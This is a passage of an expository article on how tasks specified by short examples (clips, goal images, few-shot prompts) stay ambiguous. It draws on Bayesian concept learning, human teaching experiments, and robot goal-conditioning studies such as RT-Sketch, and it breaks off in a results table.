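# Ambiguity of intent when tasks are specified by short examples instead of words

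## What an example leaves open

A person can show a machine what to do with a short example instead of describing the task. The example might be a photograph of the finished state, a clip of a few seconds, or a handful of worked examples. This method suits tasks that are awkward to put into words, but its weakness is that any short example fits many different tasks. Suppose a robot's only instruction is a three-second clip of a hand placing a red cup to the left of a sink. The person might want the robot to move this particular cup, any cup, or any red object. The object might belong anywhere to the left of the sink or only at that exact spot, and the robot might have to copy the hand's path or be free to choose its own. These three options for the object, two for the place and two for the path make twelve possible tasks, and the clip shows a successful attempt at each.

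A specification is anything a person gives an agent to convey what they want, such as a clip, a photograph, a sentence, a set of examples or a numerical reward. Task ambiguity means that more than one task fits all the information the agent has. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) uses the term in this sense and distinguishes it from an ambiguous input to a clear task. Its example of an ambiguous input is a sentence in which a nurse hands a doctor "her phone", where the task is to work out whom "her" refers to. The sentence lacks the information needed to do this. In the kitchen, the matching case would be a robot with a plain order to move red cups, facing a cup that looks red or brown depending on the light. A better camera would settle the cup's colour, but if the robot had been given a clip instead of an order, no camera would show whether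 colour mattered to the person who made it.

An intended feature is a property of the example that the person wants preserved in new situations, and an incidental feature is one the person does not care about. The pixels don't show which is which, and the same property can be either. Redness is intended when someone is laying out a matching set and incidental when someone is clearing the worktop. Incidental features can also be right next to intended ones. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person teaching a robot arm to pick up a coffee cup, with a bowl next to the cup in every recording. The recordings leave open whether the arm should reach for the cup or go to the place beside the bowl.

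### Counting the candidates

*Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) gives a very small example. A teacher in a collecting game picks up a pink circle, and the learner cannot tell whether the teacher chose it for being pink, for being circular, or for both. The two features allow four candidate tasks, including one in which neither feature matters.

More generally, suppose that $n$ yes/no features describe a scene, and that every task has the form "match the example on this subset of the features, and do as you like about the rest". Each feature is either in the subset or out of it, so one example leaves $2^n$ candidate tasks. For the clip at the sink, take six features: the object is a cup, it is red, it ends up to the left of the sink, it stands upright, it travels over the basin, and a right hand carries it. The $2^6 = 64$ candidates range from a full re-enactment that matches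 all six features to the empty subset, which allows anything at all.

The person then records a second success at the same task, in which a left hand carries a blue cup round the front of the basin and sets it down upright to the left of the sink. This clip differs from the original in $k = 3$ features: colour, route and hand. Because it is a success, it rules out every candidate that requires a red cup, the route over the basin or the right hand. The remaining candidates are the $2^{n-k} = 2^3 = 8$ subsets of the three features the clips share.

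A third clip with a green cup, the left hand and the same detour would not narrow the possibilities, because the first two clips already ruled out those three features. More clips help only if more features vary across them. Tamkin and colleagues likewise say that more worked examples will gradually identify the feature that matters, provided the features are sufficiently decorrelated, meaning that they do not keep appearing together. If every cup in a kitchen is red and nothing else is, a hundred clips of cups distinguish "cup" from "red" no better than one clip does.

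Another limit of successes is that they only remove candidates that demand too much, so "do anything at all" survives any number of them. To remove candidates that demand too little, a learner needs either a counterexample or a preference for some candidates over others. Suppose the person replays the original clip with the cup ending up to the right of the sink, and marks it as a failure. Every surviving candidate must now include the location, which reduces the eight to four. A learner that prefers the narrowest candidate that still fits would choose "an upright cup to the left of the sink" from the original eight without a counterexample.

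The sentence "Put a cup upright to the left of the sink" picks out that candidate from all 64 in one step. The speaker doesn't have to add that colour, route and hand are free, since listeners usually assume that what goes unmentioned doesn't matter. Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) point out in *The In-Context Inductive Biases of Vision-Language Models Differ Across Modalities* that an image contains all its features implicitly, so the presence of one is weak evidence that it means anything, whereas people talking to each other tend to state only what is relevant and useful.

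The saving holds only if speaker and listener share the vocabulary. Even "left" can be misunderstood, because a robot that faces the person across the counter has its left on the other side. *Show or Tell?* argues that language relies heavily on shared context and that a demonstration needs less of it. *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) cautions that when the two are compared, language may look better for complex tasks partly because people bring so many conventions and abstractions to it.

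The count is simplified. It is correct only if features vary independently, but "this particular cup" already implies both "cup" and "red", so several subsets would name the same task and the total would fall. Most features are also not yes/no, which would raise the total. "At that exact spot" could mean within one centimetre, five, or anything between. Tamkin and colleagues allow for this when they note that task ambiguity may extend over an infinitely large family of tasks.

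A more serious trouble is the assumption that the person gets everything right. The blue cup rules out "red" only if the person would have bothered to find a red one had it mattered. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe someone who shows a robot how to carry a coffee cup across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes a nearby laptop at varying distances. Perhaps the laptop does not matter. Perhaps it does, and the person had no attention to spare for it. Merker and colleagues write the probability of a recorded movement $\tau$ as

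$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big),$$

where $\phi_i(\tau)$ is the amount of feature $i$ in the movement, $\theta_i$ is how much the person cares about that feature, and $\beta_i$ is how consistently the demonstrations attend to it. Care and attention enter only as a product. If $\beta_i$ is near zero, every value of $\theta_i$ makes the recordings equally likely, and further recordings of the same inattentive kind leave the question where it was.

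### Guessing, and finding out what an agent guessed

An agent with eight candidates left still has to act, and its action will favour some of them over others. Its choice depends on its inductive bias, the tendency to prefer some generalizations over others that fit the data equally well. Gordon and desJardins (1995) quote the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition, "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples. The term is not a criticism, because a learner without any bias could only repeat what it had seen.

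In probabilistic terms, the bias is the prior, the weight given to each candidate task before the example is seen. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two tasks after the clip equal their prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the clip's probabilities under the two tasks. If "move a cup" and "move a red object" make the clip equally probable, that ratio is one and the odds do not change. The problem is acute in *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025), where a robot represents a task as a small computer program. So many programs can describe the same demonstration that the search for the right one needs a prior to guide it.

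As long as the robot stays in the original kitchen with the original cup, nobody can tell which task it inferred, because all the candidate tasks permit the same movement. A disambiguating test puts the robot in a new situation where two candidate tasks call for different behaviour. If the counter holds a blue cup and a red plate, a robot that moves the cup has generalized by kind of object, and one that moves the plate has generalized by colour. Allen and colleagues use a version from psychology called cue conflict. The learner sees a green cube with the invented name "dax" and a yellow sphere with the name "fep", and must then name a yellow cube. A learner that answers "dax" has generalized by shape, and one that answers "fep" has generalized by colour.

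Such a test separates only the candidates that predict different choices. Choosing between the blue cup and the red plate doesn't test whether the robot is aiming for an exact spot, and singling out one candidate from eight takes at least three two-way choices. The agent must also be competent enough for an observer to tell what it chose. If the robot drops both objects, the result reflects its grip rather than its goal.

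### What each kind of specification carries

**A goal image** is a picture of the scene as it should look when the task is done. Researchers can get one easily by taking the last frame of a recording, as Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues (2024) do in *RT-Sketch*. The picture fixes the cup's position more exactly than most people would in words, but it fixes the sponge, the tea towel and the lighting just as exactly. Sundaresan and colleagues call such goals over-specified and say that an image from one environment is hard to reuse in another. The picture also leaves out everything that happened before the final state. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *GROOT*, a paper on agents for the building game Minecraft, that an image of a desired house has no information about how it was built.

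A clip restores the order of events and the manner of doing them, but it also adds incidental features, such as the speed of the hand or a moment's hesitation over the basin. Clips can be short, and *Unveiling the Potential of Vision-Language-Action Models with Open-Ended Multimodal Instructions* (2025) describes video demonstrations of about four frames. Cai and colleagues prefer clips to images because clips are more expressive, but concede that a clip can also be ambiguous. This is because, as Zandonati and colleagues explain, a demonstration shows what a person did but not directly why, and people may perform the same sequence of actions for many different tasks. *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) opens with a demonstration in which a four-legged robot picks up an orange and brings it to someone. The task could be to grab an object,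 to grab an orange, or to give an orange to the user.

A clip may also lack any criterion for success. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, give the example of a robot washing a cup. Completing the motions successfully does not establish that the cup is clean, so cleanliness needs its own observable criterion.

Worked examples in a prompt pair an input with the right output, usually as text. They show the format of the answer very well but leave the rule unstated. Suppose the examples put a red cup on the left and a green plate on the right. The rule could be to sort by color or by type of object, and a green cup would go right under the first rule and left under the second.

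**A reward** is a number that scores what the agent does. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, distinguishes having an expert evaluate the agent's behaviour from having the expert demonstrate the task. A reward therefore leaves the method to the agent, which may find one the expert never thought of. Its ambiguity comes from the situations in which the agent collects it. If the red cup is the only loose object in the training kitchen, the agent gets a point at exactly the same moments whether the reward is for "cup to the left of the sink" or "red thing to the left of the sink".

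When people describe a task in a sentence, they leave out a good deal. Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, distinguish instructions that state an action ("put the yellow objects in the left bin"), an outcome ("the yellow objects should be in the left bin") and an intent ("I want the objects sorted by colour"). To measure what an instruction leaves out, they split each movement into an action, an object and a destination, and calculate the share of these components that the instruction mentions. "Put the cup away" scores two out of three because it doesn't mention a destination.

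Even when an instruction mentions a component of the task, the scene may be needed to determine what the words refer to. "Pick up the cup", an example from *AmbiK* (2025), is clear in a kitchen with one cup but ambiguous in a kitchen with several, so tasks specified in words can be ambiguous, as tasks specified in pictures can.

Verbal instructions can also leave out how to do a task or how the result should look. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) note in *π0.7* that "open the fridge door" does not specify how a robot arm should grasp the handle, and that the look of a cleanly folded t-shirt is hard to express in language. Their robot model can take a sentence together with a picture of the next stage of the task. A longer instruction can be more precise, but few people would specify a table setting by giving the distance from fork to plate in centimetres.

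### How an agent gets from a specification to behaviour

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions based on what it observes. Today, it is usually a neural network. A robot arm's policy, for example, takes in camera images and joint angles and outputs motor commands. If the network also takes a goal as input, such as a goal image or a sentence, one policy can serve many tasks.

Behavioural cloning is the plainest way to make a policy from demonstrations. A person steers the arm through the task while a computer records each observation $s$ together with the action $a$ that the person chose. Training then adjusts the policy $\pi$ to predict the action from the observation. In the form that Peng and colleagues give, it minimizes the average squared gap between the two,

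$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \pi(s) - a \rVert^2 .$$

No term in this formula represents the person's reasons. In the coffee cup example, a policy guided by the cup and a policy guided by the bowl beside it can reach the same error as long as the bowl keeps its place. Only the network's inductive bias then determines which one training produces.

A few-shot prompt contains a few worked examples of a task. The model adapts to them without any change to its weights, the numbers fixed by training. This is called in-context learning. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) illustrates it with a prompt that gives a few English words and their French translations, after which the model translates a new word. The paper credits GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with the first systematic demonstration. The mechanism was still largely unknown when Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Learning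 without training*. They showed that, for one block of a transformer (the network design behind most language models), reading the examples is mathematically equivalent to not reading them and having slightly different weights.

When an example leads to the wrong behavior, the two methods differ mainly in how hard the mistake is to correct. A cloned policy's interpretation of the task is stored in its weights, so changing it usually takes new demonstrations and more training. A model that learns in context infers the task from each prompt, so the person can add another example or a sentence of explanation and try again.

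## How people generalize from a few examples, and how they teach with them

People often settle on a rule after one or two examples, and different people tend to settle on the same one. Psychologists study this with games small enough that a researcher can list every candidate rule. The best known is the number game in Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* (1999), in which a computer program accepts some of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 and rejects the rest. Its rule might be "odd", "between 30 and 45" or "a power of three". The player sees a few accepted numbers, drawn at random, and estimates how likely the program is to accept others. Because the player never sees a rejected number, "accept everything" fits any set of examples, just as it does when the examples are all successful clips.

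Eight people rated 30 test numbers after each set of examples. After the single example 16, they gave most numbers similar ratings, with 8 slightly higher than 9 and 17 slightly higher than 87. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated powers of two nearly 1 and other numbers nearly 0. "Even numbers" and "numbers under 80" fit those four examples just as well, but people overwhelmingly ignored them. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, which share no simple mathematical property, the ratings fell gradually on both sides, dropping below one half about two or three steps beyond the smallest and largest examples.

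### The size principle

Tenenbaum explains all three patterns with one Bayesian model. In this model, each candidate rule, or hypothesis $h$, is the set of numbers it accepts. The model has three parts.

The first is the prior, which here spreads its weight over 5,083 hypotheses. Some are mathematical properties, such as odd, prime, multiples of a small number, or numbers that end in the same digit. The other 5,050 are intervals, meaning unbroken runs such as 16 to 23. Each group shares half of the total weight, with most of the intervals' half on those of medium length. Because there are so many more intervals, a single mathematical property starts with far more weight than a typical interval.

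The second part is the likelihood, the probability of seeing these examples if $h$ is the true rule. Suppose that the program picks each example at random from the numbers it accepts. If it accepts $|h|$ numbers, any particular one has a probability of $1/|h|$, and $n$ independent picks multiply:

$$P(X \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^{n} \text{ if } h \text{ contains every example, and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

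Under the size principle, when several rules fit the examples, the rules that cover fewer cases make those examples more probable, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples.

Suppose the examples 16, 8, 2 and 64 are drawn at random from the numbers that fit a rule. "Even numbers" has 50 members between 1 and 100, so the probability of drawing these four is $1/50^4$, or one in 6,250,000. "Powers of two from 2 to 64" has 6 members, so the probability is $1/6^4$, or one in 1,296. The examples therefore favour powers of two by $(50/6)^4$, or about 4,800 to 1. If the rule were "even numbers", it would be a remarkable coincidence for all four draws to be powers of two. The first example alone, 16, favours powers of two by only 8.3 to 1.

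The size principle alone can favor rules that are too narrow, so the model also needs a prior. "Powers of two except 4 and 32" has four members, so its likelihood is $(6/4)^4$, or about 5, times that of the plain powers of two. A rule that only lists the examples always has the highest likelihood. People don't consider such rules, and the model's 5,083 hypotheses don't include them.

The third part is averaging. The model doesn't pick a winner. It multiplies each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood, rescales the results so that they add up to one, and then adds up the weights of all the hypotheses that would accept the new number $y$:

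$$P(y \text{ accepted} \mid X) = \sum_{h \,:\, y \in h} P(h \mid X).$$

Suppose the only candidates are "even" and "power of two", with equal priors. After 16 alone, "even" still has about 11 per cent of the weight, so the model gives 24 an 11 per cent chance. After all four examples that chance is about 1 in 4,800, and the generalization looks like a strict rule. For 16, 23, 19 and 20, the best candidates are intervals of nearly equal size. "16 to 23" has 8 members and "15 to 24" has 10, so four examples favour the shorter one by only $(10/8)^4$, or 2.4 to 1. Many overlapping intervals therefore keep some weight, and averaging over them gives a probability that falls gradually as numbers get further from the examples.

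Tenenbaum tested what each part of the model contributes by removing it. The full model's predictions matched people's average ratings with an $R^2$ of 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match. Without the size principle, it scored 0.74, because its predictions no longer narrowed as examples accumulated. A version that kept only the narrowest rule that fitted, with no averaging, scored 0.47. It did well on the powers of two but generalized far too little elsewhere. Because there were only eight players and the model had two adjustable settings, the order of these figures is more informative than their exact values.

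The same pattern appeared when people learned invented words from photographs. People who were told that one toy animal was a "blicket" extended the word loosely to similar things. They mostly restricted a word to Dalmatians after seeing it applied to three Dalmatians, and to dogs after seeing it applied to three assorted dogs. The full model reached an $R^2$ of 0.98 on this task.

The size principle gives a reason to discard candidate tasks that demand too little, which successful clips alone do not. If the task were "do anything at all", the cup would have ended up somewhere other than the left of the sink in at least one clip.

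### When the examples are not random draws

The odds of 4,800 to 1 depend on how the examples were chosen. Suppose the player picks the same numbers, 16, 8, 2 and 64, and asks the program about each. Under both "even" and "power of two", the program is certain to accept all four, so the likelihood ratio is one and the answers don't help to choose between them. The version of the model without the size principle, which did worse on Tenenbaum's data, would be the right one here.

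A biased source is worse, because it makes the learner confidently wrong. If someone who means "even" lists powers of two because they come to mind easily, the calculation favors the wrong rule by 4,800 to 1, and more examples of the same kind increase those odds. In the kitchen where every cup is red, a robot that treated a hundred clips as random draws from all the world's cups would conclude that the person cares about redness, although the person had no other cups to film. The exponent also counts only independent draws. Four frames from one clip show the same cup four times, so a learner that treats them as four examples will be overconfident.

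People may nevertheless favour small categories even when examples are not drawn at random. *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains* (Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) describes a derivation by Navarro and Perfors that does not assume random sampling. It assumes that a learner wants to describe the world with features that pick out closely similar objects, and shows that this leads to the same preference for features that few objects share.

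Peterson and Griffiths looked for that preference in people's judgments of similarity. If the principle holds exactly, a feature shared by twice as many objects should contribute half as much to their similarity. They estimated each feature's contribution by regression and correlated it with the number of objects that have the feature. The average correlation was −0.43 across 15 categories of words, −0.63 across 17 older datasets and about −0.42 across five sets of photographs. Rarer features counted for more, but the strength of the effect varied a good deal, and they could not find out why. Judging similarity is also quite different from working out what another person wants.

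### People and language models on the same game

Nobody can mark answers in the number game as right or wrong, since several rules fit every set of examples. Ellis (2023) makes this point in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* about GPT-4, whose judgments on Tenenbaum's trials differed clearly from people's. Ellis matched people's judgments much more closely by using a language model only to propose rules in plain English. A second program then weighed 50 to 100 of these proposals by the size principle and by a prior fitted to human judgments. A language model can evidently propose the rules that people have in mind, but this result doesn't establish whether it weighs them as people do.

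Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, tested the weighing at a larger scale. They used a public collection of human answers to 255 sets of one to four numbers, in which at least nine people judged each test number. They gave the same sets to o1-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, and asked it ten times for a yes or no on every number from 1 to 100. They compared the answers using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely different ones. People's answers diverged from the Bayesian model by an average of 0.36, and o1-mini's by 0.56.

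Most of the gap came from sets with a single number. When shown only 15, people generalized partly to nearby numbers and partly to multiples of five, while o1-mini accepted little besides 15 itself. With four examples, o1-mini was about as close to the Bayesian model as people were. Bazigaran and Sohn then varied the prior's balance between mathematical rules and intervals. The best fit for people put 0.9 of the weight on mathematical rules, and the best fit for o1-mini put all the weight on them.

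They also removed parts of the model, as Tenenbaum had done. The version that fitted o1-mini best, with a divergence of 0.42, ignored the prior and chose the hypothesis with the highest likelihood. This explains the behaviour with one example, because the smallest set that contains 15 contains only 15. The same version fitted people worst, with a divergence of 0.66.

Removing the size principle barely changed how closely the model matched people. The divergence was 0.33 without it, compared with 0.36 for the standard model and 0.30 for the best-fitting one. This may be partly because the collection includes sets with a single number, where Tenenbaum's model also did well without the principle. Still, the evidence that people narrow their guesses in the way the formula prescribes is weaker here than in the original eight-person study.

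Newer models can err in the opposite direction. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of 258 psychology experiments converted so that people and AI models can take them in the same form. In one trial of the number game, with the examples 15, 39 and 35, only 18 per cent of people thought the program would also produce 41. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 answered yes in all ten of their runs, on the grounds that every number so far was odd.

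The size principle alone supports the people's responses. "Numbers from 15 to 39" has 25 members and "odd numbers" has 50, so three examples favour the interval by $2^3$, or 8 to 1. A learner needs a strong prior preference for the mathematical rule to accept 41 with confidence. Wu and colleagues describe people as hedging between the two kinds of rule, and the models as committing to the first compact rule that fits.

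They chose this trial because the gap was large, and the 18 per cent is two people out of eleven. Repeated runs of one model also vary much less than a group of people does. In their measurements, Claude Opus showed about 10 per cent of the human variability and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed 38 per cent, so a unanimous result from ten runs is weaker evidence than one from ten people. Even so, anyone who gives a model three examples and expects it to interpret them cautiously should add a fourth that breaks the pattern, or state the rule.

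### Examples chosen to teach

A good teacher chooses examples that fit the intended rule and fit rival rules badly, rather than drawing them at random. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) compares teaching "even numbers" with the examples 2, 2, 2 and with the examples 2, 18, 202. The two sets are equally probable as random draws with replacement. But a learner who sees the first will probably conclude that the rule is "the number 2", while the second rules out that reading and several others.

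To test whether people do this with actions, Ho and colleagues had 58 participants move across a grid of coloured tiles to a yellow goal. White tiles were always safe. Orange, purple and cyan were the other colours, and each was either safe or took away two points, giving eight possible combinations. All participants knew which colours were safe. Half (the "Do" group) only played for points. The other half (the "Show" group) also played for points, but knew that another person would watch their path and then play on a different grid, and that this person's points would be added to their own bonus.

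The Do group took efficient routes. The Show group wandered over several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and walked back and forth across the border between two safe colours. They returned to a square 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times in the Do group. After reaching their first coloured tile, they spent 87 per cent of their moves on coloured tiles, compared with 82 per cent in the Do group, and they spread their visits more evenly over the colours. The two groups earned about the same number of points, because detours over safe tiles did not lose them any points in this game.

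Ho and colleagues model the Show group as people who reason about an observer. The model builds this up in three steps. It begins with someone who is only doing the task, and who takes path $j$ under the point values $R$ with probability $P_{\text{doing}}(j \mid R)$, which is higher for paths that earn more. An observer sees the path and works backwards with Bayes' rule, treating all point values as equally likely at the start:

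$$P_{\text{observing}}(R \mid j) \propto P_{\text{doing}}(j \mid R).$$

Finally, the demonstrator chooses paths according to how strongly they would lead this observer to the truth:

$$P_{\text{showing}}(j \mid R) \propto P_{\text{observing}}(R \mid j)^{\alpha}.$$

A larger $\alpha$ means a demonstrator who concentrates more on the most informative paths.

A made-up example shows how this produces detours. Two routes of equal length lead to the goal, one over orange tiles and one over white. If orange is safe, a doer takes each route half the time. If orange is dangerous, a doer takes the orange route only 10 per cent of the time. For an observer who sees the orange route taken, the probability that orange is safe is therefore $0.5/(0.5+0.1) = 0.83$. For one who sees the white route taken, it is $0.5/(0.5+0.9) = 0.36$. With $\alpha = 1$, a demonstrator who knows that orange is safe takes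 the orange route $0.83/(0.83+0.36)$, or 70 per cent, of the time. With $\alpha = 2$, this rises to 84 per cent.

A model of plain planning better explained the behaviour of the Do group, while a model that included reasoning about an observer better explained that of the Show group. In an earlier experiment with three possible goals on a grid, people who were showing also favoured the approach that best distinguished their goal from the others. They took it on an average of 1.82 of three trials, against 1.05 for people who were only doing the task, even though reaching the goal would have revealed it anyway. They also swerved on the way to one goal, which the model had not predicted.

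How much a learner gains from the Show paths depends on how it learns. A standard algorithm for inferring rewards from behaviour recovered the point values better from these paths, even though it assumes that the person is merely doing the task. But behavioural cloning copies actions, so a policy trained on the Show paths would learn to walk back and forth over coloured borders as if that were part of the task.

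### What infants and children copy

Children face the same choice between copying an action and copying its purpose. Gergely, Bekkering and Király, in *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds*, argue that infants copy an unfamiliar method only if it looks like the most sensible way to reach the goal in the circumstances. In their 2002 experiment, 14-month-olds watched an adult switch on a light-box by leaning forward and touching it with her forehead. Some saw her do this with her hands free, while others saw her do it while pretending to be cold and holding a blanket around herself with both hands.

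A week later the infants were given the box. Of those who had seen the adult with her hands free, 69 per cent used their heads, against 21 per cent of those who had seen her with her hands occupied. All the infants also pressed the box with their hands at some point. On this account, the infants compared the adult's action with what an efficient person would have done. When her hands were full, she had an obvious reason to use her head, so using it needn't matter to the task. But if she used her head even though her hands were free, she must have had some other reason, which made the action worth copying.

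The groups were small, at 13 and 14 infants, so the difference is between nine children and three. Other explanations also credit the infants with less reasoning. One is that they copied the movement they were able to make. A baby has to prop itself up with its hands to lean forward and touch a box with its head. The adult with free hands did the same, but the adult in the blanket did not. Another explanation comes from a replication reported by the Max-Planck-Gesellschaft, a German research organization, in which researchers concluded that a distraction had probably caused the difference. The adult with full hands had first worn the blanket loosely and then wrapped it around herself, which gave the infants something else to look at. If either explanation is right, the experiment shows what infants could perform or what they noticed, and it is much weaker evidence that they work out which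 features are intended.

Slightly older children can seem less selective about what they copy. Horner and Whiten (2005) showed young chimpanzees and three- to four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a puzzle box with a stick. Some steps were useless, but this was visible only when the box was transparent. With the transparent box, the chimpanzees mostly dropped the useless steps, but the children kept copying them.

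Children who copy the useless steps when an adult opens a box may be failing to separate intended from incidental features. Under the model of showing, though, copying is also a reasonable response for a child who thinks the adult is teaching. Someone who only wants to open the box would skip the useless steps, so a teacher who includes them probably means something by them. Ho and colleagues cite research in which children imitated more often when the adult signalled an intention to teach. The same clip can therefore support a narrow or a broad reading, depending on whether the learner thinks the person in it is demonstrating the task or just doing it.

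### Showing against telling

Sumers and colleagues compared explanation with demonstration in the collecting game with the pink circle, and found that which worked better depended on what the teacher could see. Learners had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and pick up objects worth between −10 and 10 points. Circles gained points, squares lost points, and triangles were worth nothing. Colour set the size of the gain or loss. After each of ten rounds, the teacher either sent a chat message or replayed the round while the learner watched. All the teachers saw the objects' values, but only half also saw the colours and shapes that the learner saw. The learners' average final scores were as follows.

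| Teaching method | Teacher sees values, colours and shapes | Teacher sees values only |
|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 100 | 59 |
| Replaying the round | 98 | 105 |

People who played alone averaged 59, the same as learners who got messages from a teacher who couldn't see the colours and shapes, so those messages didn't help on average. These teachers made remarks such as which corner had been best, which didn't help in the next round because the objects were elsewhere. The demonstrators needed no common vocabulary, because they went for the valuable objects and the learners could see for themselves that these were circles.

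People learned different things from language and from demonstrations, which the scores don't show. When Sumers and colleagues estimated each learner's preferences from the objects they picked up, only those who had received messages from a fully sighted teacher gave the right weight to the most valuable combination, such as pink circles. Learners who had watched demonstrations were more likely to have learned that circles in general are good. Demonstration was less precise than language, but it still worked when teacher and learner no longer perceived the same things.

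In a follow-up with simpler values and harder rules (2023), Sumers and colleagues found a clear advantage for language. Objects came in two colours, two shapes and two fills, making eight kinds, and each object was worth plus or minus one point. The easiest rules used one feature, such as "blue is good". A harder one was "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes". Neither colour nor fill alone predicts value under that rule, because half of the pink objects are good and so are half of the filled ones. A teacher can state the rule in seven words, but a learner inferring it from someone's path must consider combinations of features.

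Among 208 pairs, language did better overall than demonstration at conveying which of the eight kinds were good, and its advantage grew as the rules got harder. People who learned from demonstrations tended to infer a simpler rule than the true one. In a second experiment with 284 pairs, hiding the features from the teacher again made language less effective and left demonstration largely unaffected. People watching demonstrations of the harder rules found their task hard, even though the demonstrators found theirs easy.

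*Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* pairs neural networks that have to develop their own code, which removes the shared conventions that help human language. A teacher network was given the value of each colour and shape and sent a student either a string of up to ten arbitrary symbols or two examples of a good choice. On new cases, demonstration worked better with three colours and three shapes, but the invented language worked better with four or more of each, and demonstration got worse as the number grew. Language also held up better when the teacher was poorly trained. When teachers had seen only 5 per cent of the possible assignments of value, only those that used symbols raised their students well above chance. In one such run the teacher used just two messages, which must have stood for something general like "these colours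 are good".

When everyone could see everything, language worked about as well as examples in the 2020 game but better in the 2023 study. The rules are a likely reason for the difference. In the earlier game, "collect circles" earned most of the available points, so learners with a rough idea of the rule scored almost as well as those with a precise one. The later study asked learners directly about all eight kinds of object, and no simpler rule approximated its harder rules well. The neural networks, which started with no vocabulary, benefited from language only when there was enough information to convey.

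The human experiments may also understate how well demonstration can work. Most of the demonstrators in 2020 played as well as they could, although their own points didn't count and they were free to do something more instructive. In the second experiment of 2023, 75 per cent of the demonstrations earned the maximum score. In Ho and colleagues' terms, these teachers were mostly doing rather than showing, and eight seconds gave them little time for anything else. Among the neural networks, teachers that learned to choose their examples did better than teachers that sent random ones.

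In both human studies, the teacher couldn't see the features. A demonstration still works in that case because the learner can see what the chosen objects have in common. If the learner couldn't see colour, no number of replays would teach a rule about pink, and a robot with a poor camera has the same problem.

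## A robot given a goal photograph, a sketch or a sentence

The people learning in the teaching games could ask themselves what a teacher meant, but a robot policy can interpret a goal only in the ways its training has prepared it for, so the form of the goal makes a large difference. Sundaresan and colleagues compared three forms by training policies on the same 80,000 or so recordings of people steering a robot through office and kitchen tasks by remote control. RT-1, an earlier policy, takes a sentence as its goal. RT-Goal-Image takes a photograph of the finished scene, and RT-Sketch takes a line drawing of it.

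### How a recording gets its goal

Each recording already had a sentence attached, such as an instruction to move a can near an apple. For RT-Goal-Image, the recording's last frame, which shows the can beside the apple, became the goal for every earlier moment. Researchers call this hindsight relabelling because it treats whatever the robot ended up doing as what it was supposed to do, and it doesn't require anyone to write a description. He and Myers (2023) point out in *Goal representations for instruction following* that any state along a recording can serve as a goal this way, even if the robot made the recording by itself.

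Training is behavioural cloning with a goal added. The policy $\pi$ learns to make the demonstrator's actions as probable as possible, by maximizing

$$J = \sum_{n}\sum_{t}\log \pi\big(a_t^n \mid g^n, o_1^n,\dots,o_t^n\big),$$

where $o_t^n$ and $a_t^n$ are the camera image and the action at moment $t$ of recording $n$, and $g^n$ is that recording's goal. In practice the policies see only the six latest camera images.

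This labelling takes no extra work, but it makes the goal photograph and the outcome the same image. Every training example ended with the can beside the apple, and with the sponge, the light on the counter and the robot's arm also matching the photograph. "Put the can beside the apple" and "reproduce this picture" fit all the recordings equally well because, as in the kitchen where every cup is red, the features always appear together.

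The 80,000 sketches were too many to draw by hand, so a neural network drew them. It had already learned to turn pictures into outlines from 1,000 internet images, each with five human drawings. Since a scene can have many valid drawings, training penalized only the difference between the network's outline and the closest of the five. One person then traced the final frames of 500 robot recordings, leaving out the robot's arm, and the network trained on these tracings before sketching the rest.

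For each recording used to train RT-Sketch, the software chose the goal image at random from a line drawing, a coloured drawing, an image with only the edges marked, and the original photograph. Some of RT-Sketch's robustness may come from this variety, and a photograph policy with equally varied training might have gained some of it too. The two visual policies share the same network design, but RT-1 has a separate input for text, so comparisons with it are a little less direct.

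### What the three policies did

The tests covered six skills, with 15 scenarios for each. Every scenario had a reference image of the starting scene, a photograph of the goal, a sentence and a sketch, so that each policy faced the same problem. To measure precision, a person picked the frame that looked closest to the goal and marked the centre of the moved object. The error is the distance in pixels between that centre and the object's centre in the goal photograph. Sixty-two people also watched videos and rated from 1 to 7 how well the robot had done what the sentence described and how well the layout matched the visual goal. Sundaresan and colleagues also counted the attempts in which the robot grasped and re-placed things excessively.

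The table gives the average error in pixels, followed by the share of attempts with excessive retrying.

| Test | Sentence (RT-1) | Sketch (RT-Sketch) | Photograph (RT-Goal-Image) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move one object near another | 5.43; 0.00 | 3.49; 0.06 | 3.89; 0.33 |
| Take an object from a drawer | 5.69; 0.00 | 4.77; 0.13 | 4.74; 0.20 |
| Open a drawer | 4.51; 0.00 | 3.34; 0.00 | 4.98; 0.07 |
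| Close a drawer | 2.69; 0.00 | 3.02; 0.00 | 3.71; 0.07 |
| Knock an object over | 7.39; 0.00 | 5.36; 0.13 | 5.63; 0.40 |
| Stand an object upright | 7.84; 0.06 | 5.08; 0.00 | 4.18; 0.27 |
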